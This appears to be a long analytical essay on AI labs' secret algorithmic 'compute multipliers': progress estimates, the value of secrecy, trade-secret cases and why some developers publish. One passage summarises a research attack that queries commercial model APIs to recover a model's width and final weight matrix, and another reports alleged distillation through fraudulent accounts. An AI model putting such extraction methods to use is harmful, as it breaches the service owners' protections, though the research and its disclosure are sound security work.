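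Leaving out reasoning models removes the clearest case of a company getting ahead through technique. According to figures 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4o scored 127. The later o3 scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of that difference. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress depends less on scale when they add ten reasoning models to their analysis, but that compute is still the largest factor.

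Kaplan and the MIT group can both be right, because the share of progress that comes from algorithms depends on how fast compute is growing. When compute rises 5,000-fold, a 7.5x gain from shared algorithmic progress is about a fifth of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. If a company's training runs stay the same size for a year, every gain must come from something other than larger runs. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of overall progress at perhaps 60 or 80 percent, which is compatible with a much lower share in 2023 and 2024.

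Kaplan's statement also doesn't distinguish private algorithms from shared ones. Anthropic could owe nearly all its recent progress to algorithms and still have no advantage over OpenAI, if OpenAI had found equally good ones.

### Compute also buys techniques

A research program can be expensive even if its training runs are small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the price DeepSeek gave for pretraining V3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but Kaplan says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning also need vast amounts of compute, which he still considers perhaps the most important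 resource in AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same researchers and four times the research compute, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. A rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the chips would progress about a third as fast. A company that appears unusually skilled in a regression like the MIT one may therefore owe part of that result to having more chips for research.

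### Why estimates of yearly progress run from 3x to 60x

The older estimates of about 3x a year mostly describe pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that gives the sixfold figure, measures finished models. Epoch AI combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To get from capability to algorithms, it then assumed

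capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Subtracting the part due to compute leaves b, and its rise over time gives the yearly rate.

The weak point in this estimate is k, the amount b rises with ten times more compute. Epoch AI estimated k from only 12 models, all from the Llama families. If b rises by 0.3 in a year, the gain is 10^(0.3/0.4), or 5.6x, when k is 0.4, but 10x when k is 0.3. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate, though the true figure could be much lower or higher.

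*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an old model falls. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, it fits a trend line over time through the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold reduction per year, and the median gives 16-fold. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was seven and a half months older, and beat it.

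This method counts advantages that Epoch AI tries to exclude. A follower can train on text written by a stronger model, and the stronger model's compute doesn't appear in the follower's total. Followers also know that the goal is reachable. Leaders have no stronger model to learn from, so a 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed to catch up isn't evidence that leaders become 60 times as efficient each year.

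Commenters raised other objections to the number. One argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which had used a great deal of compute for their ability, set the starting points too high and exaggerated later progress. The author removed both models and got 44x, with the median still at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result. A better objection was that the individual slopes ranged from 2x a year to almost 30,000x. Developers may also have trained newer models more directly for the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more when they answer.

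By the end, the two sides' estimates were close. The author's overall guess was 20x a year, with an 80 percent range from 2x to 200x, and the critic's forecast for one specific case implied about 13x. Epoch AI had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and found a median of about 10x, but considered it too unreliable for the main text. So a fair reading of the evidence on catching up seems to be 10x to 20x a year, not 60x.

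Companies' own figures may also differ. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that rumors of 10x gains a year come from comparing this year's model with the scaling curve of last year's algorithms. In his hypothetical example, the new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the old algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3x. At last year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is only 2.5x, because some of the new techniques help more at larger scales.

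### Two sceptics

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the fast yearly rates combine several different things. He estimates that, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency by less than 10x in total, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes 2x or 3x to mixtures of experts, less than 1.5x to five smaller changes combined, and another 2x to anything he may have missed. He puts more efficient attention for long texts in a separate category, which he can't quantify.

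He treats savings from better use of hardware as real but limited, since no chip can run at more than 100 percent of its capacity. These savings are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, sees utilization fall from 60 to 40 percent, and raises it back to 60. Its engineers may call that a 1.5x multiplier. An outsider who has already counted all the new chips at 60 percent would count the gain twice by applying that multiplier as well.

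Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing. The original cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He divides the 600-fold drop into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from hardware-specific optimization and 8x from better data. The division is guesswork, and he says he has never trained a language model.

Byrnes's case against Amodei's estimate of 4x a year is weaker than his breakdown of the gains. He says the estimate implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he finds absurd. But Amodei gave 4x as the current rate and 1.68x as the rate in 2020. If the rate rose steadily between those dates, seven years of progress would come to about 330x. Byrnes's own figures for nanochat multiply to 100x, excluding hardware. Most of the disagreement is about whether data and optimization should count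 as multipliers. If they shouldn't, architecture has contributed only a small part of the total, and a secret about architecture is worth correspondingly less.

Nesov made a different argument in late 2024, when another forum user claimed that improvements to the original Transformer already added up to more than 1,000x. Meta had just described Llama 3.1 405B in detail, a conventional dense model that was trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came close to the best closed models. If Meta could do this with well-known methods and about as much compute as the leaders, Nesov reasoned, the leaders couldn't have much of an advantage from private techniques. A 1,000x gain would also have let someone match Llama with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, for about $300,000, and nobody had done so.

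Nesov's argument was a good one against 1,000x, but it now looks weak as an argument about the leaders' secrets. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and beat Llama on most benchmarks with about a twelfth of the compute, so large gains over Meta's recipe were available at the time. Nesov also had to assume that the leading companies used about as much compute as Meta. If outsiders were overestimating the leaders' compute then, as McCandlish says they do for Anthropic now, the leaders might have been well ahead in efficiency without anyone noticing. In his December 2026 comment, Nesov guesses that new pretraining multipliers found that year are worth about 3x.

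### What a private multiplier is worth

One way to value a secret is by the time it would take a rival to make up the difference. If the rival's efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a multiplier m puts its owner ahead by

12 × ln(m) / ln(r) months

The table applies this to the three sizes of multiplier that Amodei described.

| Rival's progress per year | 1.2x multiplier | 2x multiplier | 10x multiplier |
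|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2 months | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6x | 1 month | 5 months | 15 months |
| 16x | 3 weeks | 3 months | 10 months |

The top two rows apply to a frontier competitor that has to make its own discoveries, and the bottom row applies to a follower that can learn from the leader's released models. A rival can also catch up by buying more compute. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fast enough that six months of growth is equivalent to a 2x multiplier, if the extra chips go into training.

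The lead disappears sooner if the rival finds the same technique. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests one example of how long that takes. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, OpenAI benefited from a very valuable technique about a year before Anthropic did. Other people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with its research. If they are right, the example doesn't apply.

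By November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's released models were close. On Anthropic's index, its own Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested Claude in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in a public one. The score of Anthropic's best released model had risen 9.5 points since June, so a 3-point gap is less than two months of progress. The gap shows only the net effect of all the differences between the two companies, including their compute. If each had private techniques worth a 5x compute multiplier that the other lacked, the two advantages would cancel out, but a third company with the same chips and neither set of techniques would be 5x behind both in effective compute.

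## Why do developers keep multipliers secret, and how well does secrecy work?

A company whose private techniques put it 5x ahead of a rival with the same chips could lose most of that advantage by publishing them. That is enough reason for many developers to keep their techniques secret, but they also say they want to keep them from hostile governments and anyone who might build something dangerous. Secrecy is hard to maintain because many employees need to know a technique to do their work, and any of them can take a job with a competitor.

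### What a secret is worth

A rough formula for the commercial value of a secret multiplier m is

value = (m − 1) × S × T

Here S is the company's yearly spending on compute, and T is the number of years nobody else has the multiplier. A company that spends $10 billion a year and keeps a 1.2x multiplier to itself for six months gains 0.2 × $10 billion × 0.5, or $1 billion. A rival of the same size would have to spend about that much on extra compute to keep up.

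The formula assumes the multiplier applies to all of the company's compute. If pretraining takes a fifth of the budget, a multiplier that works only in pretraining is worth $200 million. The formula also works poorly for very large multipliers. By the formula, a 10x multiplier held for six months is worth $45 billion, but no rival could buy ten times as many chips at short notice, so the rival would fall behind.

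Even so, the sums are large enough to justify a lot of effort. Betker wrote in *Compute Multipliers* that Amodei considers multipliers among Anthropic's most valuable corporate secrets. At Anthropic's recent spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter, the same 1.2x would be worth up to $4 billion over six months. A thief gains in proportion to its own compute, so a company spending $500 million a year would get only $50 million from the secret over the same period.

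### The reasons developers give

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the stronger reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important.

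Google's researchers had published the Transformer in a paper, and the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was known for publishing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had become slower to release research. Current and former researchers described stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. Google said its policy updates would let its teams keep publishing. A six-month embargo on a 1.2x multiplier would be worth the $1 billion in the example above if no rival found the technique in the meantime.

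Amodei's argument is more about governments. He told Patel in 2023 that a competitor's leak helps Anthropic in a narrow sense but is good for nobody in the long run, and he urged other companies to guard their secrets too. In early 2025, he told Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the United States could hope for a lead over China of two years at most, and might spend six months of it making its own systems safe. He was talking mainly about chip exports and the theft of finished models, but leaked multipliers could also shorten that lead. A leaked 2x multiplier would cancel out an export restriction that had halved a country's supply of chips.

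Techniques may also be more useful to a rival state than a stolen model, because the state can apply them to every later model it builds. Amodei told Schneider that running a stolen model is not that difficult, but using it to develop the next one is much harder, because its makers optimized it for a different cluster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for guarding algorithmic secrets in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that companies were beginning to worry about the theft of trained parameters, but that their algorithmic secrets were arguably more important at that stage. He expected several years of algorithmic progress to be worth as much as a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He also thought the companies would discover the key ideas for human-level AI within a year or two, and that China would get those ideas unless security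 improved.

Aschenbrenner's 10x to 100x is an upper limit on what a thief could gain, because stealing a technique helps only those who don't already have it. The estimate covers the whole industry's progress over several years, including ideas that Chinese companies would find for themselves. A month before his essays came out, DeepSeek had published latent attention, an original design that American companies could copy.

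The safety argument for secrecy is that multipliers make dangerous models cheaper to train. If a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon cost $1 billion to train, a 10x multiplier would cut the cost to $100 million, which more people could afford. This reasoning doesn't apply to methods for making models safer, and Amodei told Schneider he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

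Hiding a multiplier serves all these purposes, so outsiders can't tell from a company's silence which one it cares about most. Some other decisions are easier to interpret. According to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind also held back research that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models, which is hard to explain as a national security or safety measure.

### Telling as few people as possible

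Amodei told Patel that a 1,000-person company where everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. With compartmentalization, a fairly large number of people could leak one secret, but very few could leak them all.

Limiting how many people know each secret can make it last much longer. Suppose that 200 people work with ten secrets, and that each person has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking everything they know. If all 200 know all ten secrets, the chance of keeping them for a year is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent, and the chance of a leak reaches 50 percent after about two months. If each person knows only one secret, so that 20 people know each, a given secret has a 67 percent chance of lasting the year, and the chance that it leaks reaches 50 percent after about 21 months. Somebody is just as likely to leak something in either case, but under compartmentalization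 that person gives away one secret instead of ten.

This assumes that secrets leak one at a time. The code that trains a model has to include every technique the model uses, so anyone who can copy all the code can take every secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it let only a small group of engineers and executives see the code for its Grok models, required multi-factor authentication for cloud storage and watched for unusual downloads, according to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, an article from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI nevertheless accuses one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading the entire Grok source code to his personal accounts.

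Compartmentalization also makes research harder. Ten multipliers form 45 pairs, and the multipliers in any pair may overlap or conflict. A researcher who knows about only three multipliers can investigate only three pairs. Researchers may also spend months solving a training problem that another team has already solved. Because gains overlap, a few people have to know all the multipliers to assemble the final model, which makes those people a bottleneck and the most valuable targets for a spy.

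A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute loses $2 billion over the following year if it fails to find one 1.2x multiplier. That is twice what it gains by hiding an existing 1.2x multiplier for an extra six months. If secrecy prevents even one small discovery a year, it has to protect several others to be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that tighter security can slow research. He argued that a company that loses 10 percent of its research speed this way may fall behind its competitors, so each company has a reason to do too little to protect its secrets, even if the country would benefit from all of them accepting the delay.

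He also pointed to quantitative trading firms as proof that companies can keep such secrets. An hour's conversation could reveal the methods behind such a firm's profits, yet the firms keep their advantage. But many of them use contracts that make departing employees wait months before joining a competitor, and such contracts are generally void in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

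### Why companies rely on trade secrets

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for 20 years from filing, even against someone who later invents the same thing independently. In return, the application has to explain the invention well enough for other experts to use it, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Patenting a compute multiplier is a bad trade because a competitor could use the method inside its own data center, where the patent owner can't see it, and the finished model might show no trace of it. American courts also don't allow patents on mathematical formulas as such, which could rule out patents on some of Amodei's one-line equations.

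Google did patent the Transformer. The patent has not stopped its competitors from building their products on the same design.

Companies in other industries also often prefer secrecy. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) and found that the laboratories generally relied more on secrecy and on being first than on patents. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits partly because they have so few other intellectual-property protections.

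An owner suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has to show that the information is a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Compartmentalization therefore also serves as evidence of reasonable steps. But the act allows competitors to discover the same information independently or work it out by examining a product. Anthropic would have no claim against OpenAI for finding one of Anthropic's multipliers through OpenAI's own experiments.

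California law makes it easy for people to take their knowledge elsewhere. It voids most non-compete clauses and rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which in some other states lets a company sue when a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee is bound to use the company's secrets. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains that possessing a secret isn't misappropriation in California, however likely its future use may seem. Employees have less freedom in Britain, where Google DeepMind was using non-compete agreements of up to a year for some of its staff, Business Insider reported in April 2025.

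### What the courts have decided

xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. In its amended complaint, it listed Grok's full source code and architecture among the secrets it said employees had taken. The list also included designs for computing clusters, methods for building data centers, and business plans. xAI accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to a personal device before joining OpenAI.

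Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint on February 24, 2026. According to Beck Reed Riden, she found that xAI had described what the employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. Earlier, xAI had obtained a court order that temporarily kept Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work there, xAI had little basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

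xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood, according to blog.raed.co's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. So by then the dispute was mainly about training methods, not architecture.

Lin dismissed this complaint on June 15, without allowing xAI to amend it again. She ruled that asking a new hire to discuss past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In July, xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Neither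 dismissal settled whether Grok's architecture was a trade secret.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI supercomputers, not the architecture of its AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's chips and systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Prosecutors used "architecture" to mean the design of the chips. Such secrets can speed up training without changing the model, as FlashAttention does.

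In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the economic-espionage part of the verdict because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven convictions for trade-secret theft stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

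Both cases began with people who copied files or allegedly did so. Proving that someone had stolen an idea would be much harder, because a researcher who memorizes a one-line equation leaves no download record. Copying a whole code base does leave a record, but the owner then has to show that some part of the code influenced another company's model. According to Tishler, showing this may require access to the competitor's internal systems, which the owner doesn't get until its lawsuit survives the first attempt to dismiss it.

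Courts sometimes accept indirect evidence. Tishler describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former executive of taking its code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. An expert for WeRide said nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. This argument is harder to make about language models, because every leading developer improves so quickly that a sudden jump in ability is not unusual.

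### How long do secrets last?

The classic evidence comes from outside AI. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, collected estimates from 100 American manufacturing firms. On average, competitors learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. It generally took them about a year or less to get detailed information about how a new product or process worked. Decisions about processes leaked more slowly than decisions about products, by less than six months on average. In the study, information spread through employees who changed jobs, informal contacts between engineers, suppliers, customers, patent applications and the study of competitors' products.

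A compute multiplier resembles a manufacturing process because customers see only the result. But the firms Mansfield studied made physical goods four decades ago, and they were estimating something they could not observe directly. Copying a technology also takes more than knowing how it works. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitation took about 70 percent as long as the original development and cost about 65 percent as much.

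The best-known leak in AI is that GPT-4 used a mixture of experts. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In June, the programmer George Hotz said on the *Latent Space* podcast that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported instead that the model had 16 experts per layer, with two running for each token, and about 1.8 trillion parameters in all. OpenAI didn't confirm either version. In March 2024, Nvidia presented a performance chart for its new chips that included a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T," which many people took as a hint about GPT-4 from a supplier.

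Mistral released Mixtral, an influential open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in December 2023. xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a much larger one, in March 2024. Meta kept its Llama 3 models dense and didn't switch to mixture of experts until Llama 4 in April 2025, about two years after GPT-4's release.

The rumors may have had little to do with this. Google had published the method years earlier, so other developers already knew how it worked. In 2023 they learned that OpenAI had probably used it for its most important training run. This was useful to know because a failed run at that scale wastes a great deal of money, but it didn't show them how OpenAI had done it. DeepSeek published its own version with many small experts in January 2024 rather than copying the rumored design.

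Latent attention is a useful comparison because DeepSeek didn't keep it secret. DeepSeek explained the design in its V2 report in May 2024 and released the model's weights. That September, the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB used latent attention in MiniCPM3, a model with 4 billion parameters. Moonshot used it in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z AI used it in GLM-5 in early 2026. Some other large developers never adopted it. MiniMax and Alibaba continued to use shared heads, then moved to other designs.

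| Step | Mixture of experts, counted from GPT-4's release | Latent attention, counted from DeepSeek's V2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Public account of its use | 3 months, by rumor | Immediate, by its developer |
| Early open-weight model from another developer | 9 months (Mixtral) | 4 months (MiniCPM3) |
| Very large open-weight model from another developer | 12 months (Grok-1) | 14 months (Kimi K2) |
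| Later adoption by another major developer | 25 months (Llama 4) | 21 months (GLM-5) |

In both cases, very large models from other developers appeared about a year later, although OpenAI disclosed nothing and DeepSeek explained everything. Two cases can't establish a rule, and these two differ in an important way, since mixtures of experts already had a long public history. But they suggest that much of the delay comes from testing a design, writing software for it and waiting for the next big training run. A developer benefits from some of that delay even if it publishes. If a company would have a technique to itself for 12 months after publishing it, or for 18 months by hiding it, secrecy accounts for only six months of T in the formula.

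The available examples probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Outsiders can tell how long a secret lasted only after it has come out, so a multiplier that a company has kept secret since 2022 wouldn't be among the examples. Mansfield's survey avoids part of this problem because he asked firms about their own technology.

### How techniques reach competitors

Simple ideas probably spread fastest when staff change employers. A researcher can remember a one-line equation, and Lin's ruling treats conversations about a candidate's past work as a routine part of hiring. Even a researcher who reveals no secrets brings useful judgment. For example, someone who has watched an approach fail at large scale can steer a new employer toward something else without saying why.

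Apple, which sued OpenAI over hardware secrets in July 2026, says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, according to The Next Web. That figure doesn't show which techniques they brought with them. Legal threats may also make people more careful. Li lost his job offer before any court had decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

Independent discovery is easier to document. In February 2025, DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention and Moonshot published Mixture of Block Attention within two days of each other. Both are sparse attention methods that divide earlier text into blocks and let the model choose which blocks to read in detail. Two days was too short for either team to have developed and tested its method after seeing the other's paper. If either company had kept its method secret, the other's paper would still have made much the same idea public.

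A similar thing happened with reasoning models. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full chain of reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. These ideas concerned training rather than architecture, but they were far more valuable than a typical 1.2x multiplier and stayed exclusive for less time than most of Mansfield's manufacturing secrets. Other developers may have been slower to catch up. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic took about a year.

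OpenAI helped its competitors just by releasing o1. They could see that the model did better when it reasoned for longer, and OpenAI had said that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning. Knowing that one direction has already worked greatly helps a company decide where to use its research compute.

Sometimes outsiders can measure part of a hidden architecture directly. For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen requests to commercial models. The last step in such a model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens:

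scores = W × (internal list)

The matrix W is fixed, so the lists of scores can vary in at most h independent directions, no matter how many requests someone sends. The researchers collected more than h lists and counted the independent directions, which gave them h, the model's width. For less than $20, they recovered the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

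Width alone is not a compute multiplier, and the attack doesn't reveal how a model's attention works or how its developer trained it. Prices and response times offer other clues, but these are ambiguous and more useful for checking a rumor than for reconstructing a method. A cheap, fast model might have few active parameters, a small cache or better chips, or its developer might be selling it at a loss.

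A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning the techniques behind it, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Compartmentalization doesn't prevent this, because competitors collect the answers through the product. Amodei told Schneider that some companies hide their models' chains of thought partly because this makes distillation much harder.

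Distillation doesn't give the copier the original developer's multiplier, so the copier still needs the full amount of compute to train a model that goes beyond what it copied. For architecture, independent discovery is the best documented of these routes, though staff moves may matter more than anyone can show. A year is a reasonable guess for how long an important architectural secret stays exclusive among well-funded competitors. A simple idea that many people are already looking for may last only a few months, while a method that depends on much specialized software could last considerably longer than a year.

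A secret can also become worthless without leaking. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over self-driving trucks in which neural network design mattered. CreateAI accused Bot Auto, which its former chief executive founded, of taking its methods for labeling road images. CreateAI had developed these methods for convolutional networks, an older design that needed people to label enormous numbers of images. Bot Auto used a Transformer, which needed far less labeling.

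In September 2026, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to grant CreateAI a temporary injunction, partly because the evidence suggested that its labeling methods weren't particularly useful for Bot Auto's design. The court didn't rule that obsolete information loses legal protection. CreateAI had also claimed the arrangement of sensors on its trucks as a secret, but that claim had failed because the company had shown the arrangement in a presentation to investors.

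## Why do some developers publish, and what does science lose when others do not?

Most developers publish some of their work and withhold the rest. A company can let anyone download a model while keeping secret how the model was made, or describe a method in a paper without releasing a model. The word "open" therefore covers policies that give outside researchers very different things to work with.

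### Four levels of openness

Weights are the trained parameters. Anyone with enough memory can use them to run the model, test it or train it further. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's parts, described well enough that another developer could build an untrained copy. The training recipe is how the developer trained the model, including the optimizer, the learning rates and the stages of training. Data with code means the training text and the programs that prepared it and ran the training, which would let someone repeat the whole run.

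Releasing a model's weights almost automatically reveals its architecture, because users need code that puts the parameters in the right places. But it reveals very little of the training recipe, since nobody can work out the learning-rate schedule from the trained weights.

| Developer | Weights | Architecture | Training recipe | Data with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
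| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Much of it | Some code, no data |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Much of it | Some code, no data |
| Google | Gemma only | Gemma only | Parts, for Gemma | No |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss only | gpt-oss only | Very little | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Very little | No |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with their training text, code and intermediate versions. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI those of gpt-oss, but both companies keep their best models closed. Google has disclosed that Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture of experts, but not its size. When Anthropic published loss curves in December 2026, outsiders learned how well its models had trained, but not how to train similar ones.

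Complete openness is rare even among developers known for being open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. One exception Mozilla describes is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

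### Why DeepSeek gives its methods away

In July 2024, two months after DeepSeek published latent attention, a Chinese interviewer asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether competitors would quickly copy it. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, Liang answers that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was its team. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, but a group then spent months getting it to work, and a competitor that copies the result doesn't gain that experience.

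Liang also said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, that technical people take great satisfaction in seeing others follow their work, and that openness earns the company respect. These benefits may matter more to DeepSeek than to richer companies, since a company that can't match their salaries can still offer its staff public credit. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Publishing has become harder at Google DeepMind, and one former scientist there told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a career killer for a researcher.

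The claim that publishing "costs nothing" is close to true for a small company but false for a large one, because a secret multiplier is worth more to a company that spends more on compute. A company that is behind also reveals less by publishing. Liang estimated in the same interview that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the world's best because of weaker model structure and training dynamics, and that data doubled the requirement again. If he was right, the leaders had less to gain from DeepSeek's papers than DeepSeek would have had from theirs.

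Liang rejects the sceptical explanation that DeepSeek publishes because it is behind, according to a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). He criticizes competitors who treat open source as something forced on them, calls open source part of DeepSeek's vision, and says the company's strongest future models will be open too. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it. But Fortune (2026) reported that Liang suspended a fundraising round partly out of frustration at the online reports of his remarks, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

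According to the transcript, DeepSeek makes money from models that anyone can download by selling a hosted service, priced to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. Liang says other companies can't make a profit by hosting the same model at that price. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that business customers who run the models on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing, so its revenue has to come from customers who find the hosted service cheaper or easier.

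This works only while DeepSeek can run its models more cheaply than anyone else, and in October 2026 it gave away some of that advantage too by releasing DeepInfer, the software behind its own large-scale service. Two weeks later, DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi told a conference that it is natural for a developer who finds a cheaper training method or a better model structure to publish it immediately so that others can test and use it. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026), Gao says AI developers are competing against time rather than each other.

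DeepSeek has since put conditions on its openness. Its risk policy, published on December 3, 2026, sorts each new model into one of three tiers in areas such as cyberattacks and biological hazards. If a model is weaker than the best open one, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. If it matches the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can release it as open weights only if an analysis shows a documented safety margin, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The strictest test therefore applies when DeepSeek catches up with its closed rivals, which is also when it would start to lose more by being open.

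The policy's tiers apply to open weights and hosted services, not papers, so DeepSeek could hold back a model and still publish the multiplier that reduced the compute it needed. It could also release a model without publishing the multiplier. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that every general-purpose model will get a model card, but a technical report only where appropriate.

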